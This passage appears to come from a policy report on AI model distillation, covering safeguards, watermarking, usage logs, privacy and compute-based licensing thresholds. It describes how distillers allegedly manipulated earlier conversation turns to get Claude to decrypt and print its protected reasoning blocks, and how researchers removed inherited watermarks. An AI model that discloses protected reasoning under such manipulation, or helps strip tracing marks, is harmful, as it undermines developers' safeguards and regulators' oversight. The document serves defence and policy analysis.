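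The advisory's recommendations are not legally binding. NSA, CISA and FBI want developers to watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to compare findings with cloud companies and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. That might work, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. The alterations would also interfere with the re-computation checks on outgoing answers, because an altered answer no longer matches what the declared model would have produced. The developer would have to log each alteration for the verifier.

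### Hiding the reasoning

Developers can also withhold the most useful part of an answer. Programmers who use Claude receive its reasoning as an encrypted block, which they send back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents by changing the earlier conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly replayed blocks in new sessions for the same purpose.

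Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's remedy, a system that now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error otherwise. On some models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it, so distillers can't move a collection of blocks to new accounts after a ban. The change also causes trouble for the many honest programmers who shorten long conversations or switch tools halfway through. They can drop the blocks, but then the model loses its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens.

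Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have reduced the data attackers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times, the company puts its safety system's false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a service with 10 million requests a day could block up to 10,000 legitimate ones. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the company has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This makes repeated attempts expensive but also penalises customers blocked by mistake.

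Anthropic made these measurements itself, and they have not been independently audited. They cover only one company and can't include reasoning extracted without detection. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say the restrictions pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. A regulator would therefore need to set a minimum standard for every licensee whose model is worth distilling.

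### A watermark in the words

A developer that can't stop distillation may be able to prove afterwards that it happened. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known way of marking text. Before the model chooses each word (strictly, each token), the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to select a list of words from the vocabulary, then makes those words slightly more likely. The list changes with the preceding word, so readers are unlikely to notice the pattern, but someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many words in the text fall on them.

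If a fraction g of words would fall on the list by chance, and s of n words do, then

z = (s − gn) / √(ng(1 − g))

For 200 words, of which 130 are marked, with half the vocabulary on each list,

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Unmarked text has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring this high. Google has used a related method, SynthID, in Gemini. In a test on nearly 20 million answers, users rated marked and unmarked text about equally.

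Watermarking needs some freedom in the choice of words. An essay offers plenty, but a line of code or an equation often has only one sensible continuation. Unfortunately, distillers mostly want code and logical reasoning. When they use the teacher model to grade answers, a score from one to ten leaves almost no room for a watermark.

### Whether the student inherits the mark

A student trained on marked text may pick up a faint preference for the marked words. If 51% of its words are marked, where chance would give 50%, then z = 0.02 × √n, and the verifier needs about 45,000 words to reach the score that 200 words gave before. The verifier can collect that many if it can question the student freely. But it has to count each repeated phrase only once, because a phrase the student often repeats could otherwise produce a high score by itself.

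Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They had a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights write watermarked instructions and answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model of the same size on data that included them. With access to the fine-tuned model's weights, they could examine its predictions after only the word sequences that the watermark would have influenced. They detected the training with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

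Their student's developer wasn't trying to hide. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, found that students could learn to write watermarked text themselves, but that further fine-tuning on ordinary text could remove the habit. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, where they played the part of a distiller who wants to get rid of the mark. They tried three methods on several pairs of models:

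- having another model rephrase the teacher's answers before training;
- estimating which words the watermark favours and rephrasing the answers to avoid them;
- training on the marked answers, then using the same estimate to cancel the preference whenever the student writes.

The second and third methods removed the inherited mark. The third also preserved what the student had learned and needed little extra computation, so it would be the obvious choice for a capable company.

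*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes a stronger mark. The teacher's software uses a stand-in for the student to work out which words would leave the clearest trace after fine-tuning, and favours those instead of arbitrary ones. In tests on school mathematics problems and general conversations, this mark was easier to detect than an ordinary watermark for the same loss of quality, even when the student's design was unknown. This makes watermarks more useful against careless distillers, but a determined one can still look for a way to cancel the new mark.

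A positive test can also have an innocent explanation. People post Claude's and Gemini's answers online, and a developer who collects web pages for training collects those answers too. If a test can, in some settings, detect marked text that makes up 5% of the training data, a verifier needs to know how much marked text a developer would have collected from the web without trying to copy a model. The base-rate problem from the search for stolen weights also applies here.

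A developer could mark each account's answers with a separate key to trace any transcript found on sale to the account that collected it. But a student model trained on answers from 24,000 accounts would contain only a tiny share of each mark. The developer therefore needs one key for the whole service to test whether a student model was trained on its answers, and additional keys for individual accounts to trace transcripts.

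### Logs, identity checks and privacy

Developers currently catch distillation mainly through usage logs. A log with the time, account, payment method, network address and content of each request lets them connect accounts that look harmless individually. A regulator could also use the log as evidence for or against an accusation like those against Moonshot, provided that the developer had committed to its contents before the dispute began.

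Identity checks make each new account harder to get. Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and that it bans those who fail. These checks don't stop people who use credentials stolen from a real, verified customer, or resellers who pass their own check and then sell the transcripts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes another difference from checks on companies that rent training clusters. Those companies are large, identifiable customers with long jobs, whereas a model service handles a huge number of small requests, many sent by programs.

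He classifies 20 ways of governing models in use and finds that the technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial operation. That technology is enough to govern ordinary users and cooperative companies, but he rates none of the 20 adequate against a company serving a model with the backing of a capable state. He also found that none of the three training-compute regimes he examined (European, American and British) imposes obligations on running a model, so none would require the logs.

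Monitoring every query intrudes considerably on users' privacy. Ansari points out that it does so much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law lags behind the technology. According to Anthropic's September report, logs of the relayed traffic contained passwords for a Russian government database, surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu and the personal details of hundreds of Xiaomi's users. Few of these people could have known that Anthropic would receive their data.

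A regulator could limit the damage to privacy by leaving the conversations with the developer and receiving only totals, such as the number of tokens each verified customer bought per month and how many of its accounts the developer had linked. An inspector would read conversations only from suspicious clusters of accounts, ideally with a court's permission. The totals wouldn't expose a campaign spread over many false names, so the regulator would still rely mostly on the developer to detect one. The identity checks also create a new collection of passport and face scans that thieves could steal.

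### Whose computing counts

Distillation also complicates the licence threshold. Suppose a student model has 30 billion weights and trains on 5 trillion tokens, 50 billion of which are answers from a teacher model. The teacher uses 200 billion weights per token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and generating answers takes about two.

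| What the regulator counts | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 9.0 × 10²³ |
| The same, plus generating the teacher's answers | 9.2 × 10²³ |
| The same, plus the teacher's own training | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

Under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, the student model needs a licence only if the teacher's training counts towards the student's total. Generating the teacher's answers adds little to that total.

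*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that a developer should count everything it spends on a project, including the training of its own teacher model. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out R1, the model it learned from. Without such a rule, a developer could move most of its computing into the teacher and present the student as a small project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving abandoned branches out of the count, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole.

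Under the proposal, a developer that buys answers from another company's model would estimate the computing used to answer its queries. Models and data that it obtains openly for free would be exempt, partly because nobody can establish how much computing went into producing them. The exemption wouldn't cover the developer's own recent releases. Otherwise, it could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the earlier computing.

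These rules are sensible, but they let a company avoid the licence requirement by buying answers from a rival. In the example, a company that trains its own teacher has a total of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while one that buys the same answers has a total of 9.2 × 10²³ and needs no licence. Counting all of the rival's training compute towards the second company's total would close this gap, but then any start-up that fine-tuned a small model on a thousand purchased answers would also need a licence.

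Casper and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for money spent on queries, since the bills are easy to audit. That helps with honest buyers, but a distiller who uses stolen cards will have no bill in its accounts. A better trigger might be the student model's abilities. The licensee would declare every teacher model and the number of tokens taken from each, and above a certain number the regulator would test the student regardless of its total training compute. The EU's AI Act already lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count towards a model's training compute, but the passage doesn't mention training the model that generated the data.

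### Labels for the public

Several governments already require marks on AI-generated content for a different purpose, which is to help people recognise a fake photograph or an automated article. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that AI generated them. It began to apply in August 2026, with more time for systems already on the market. China has required visible labels and hidden data in files since September 2025.

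A regulator tracing distillation needs to know which model produced the content and, if possible, which customer received it, while a reader needs to know only whether a machine made it. A public label works best if anyone can check it, but a distiller could use the same check to confirm that rephrasing had removed the mark. The key used for tracing therefore has to stay secret until the regulator needs it.

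Labels stored beside the text are lost when a distiller saves only the words for training. A provider that already has to watermark its text could add a secret mark for tracing with little extra effort. The mark would have to be specific to that provider, because one shared by the whole industry would reveal only that a student model had learned from some AI model.
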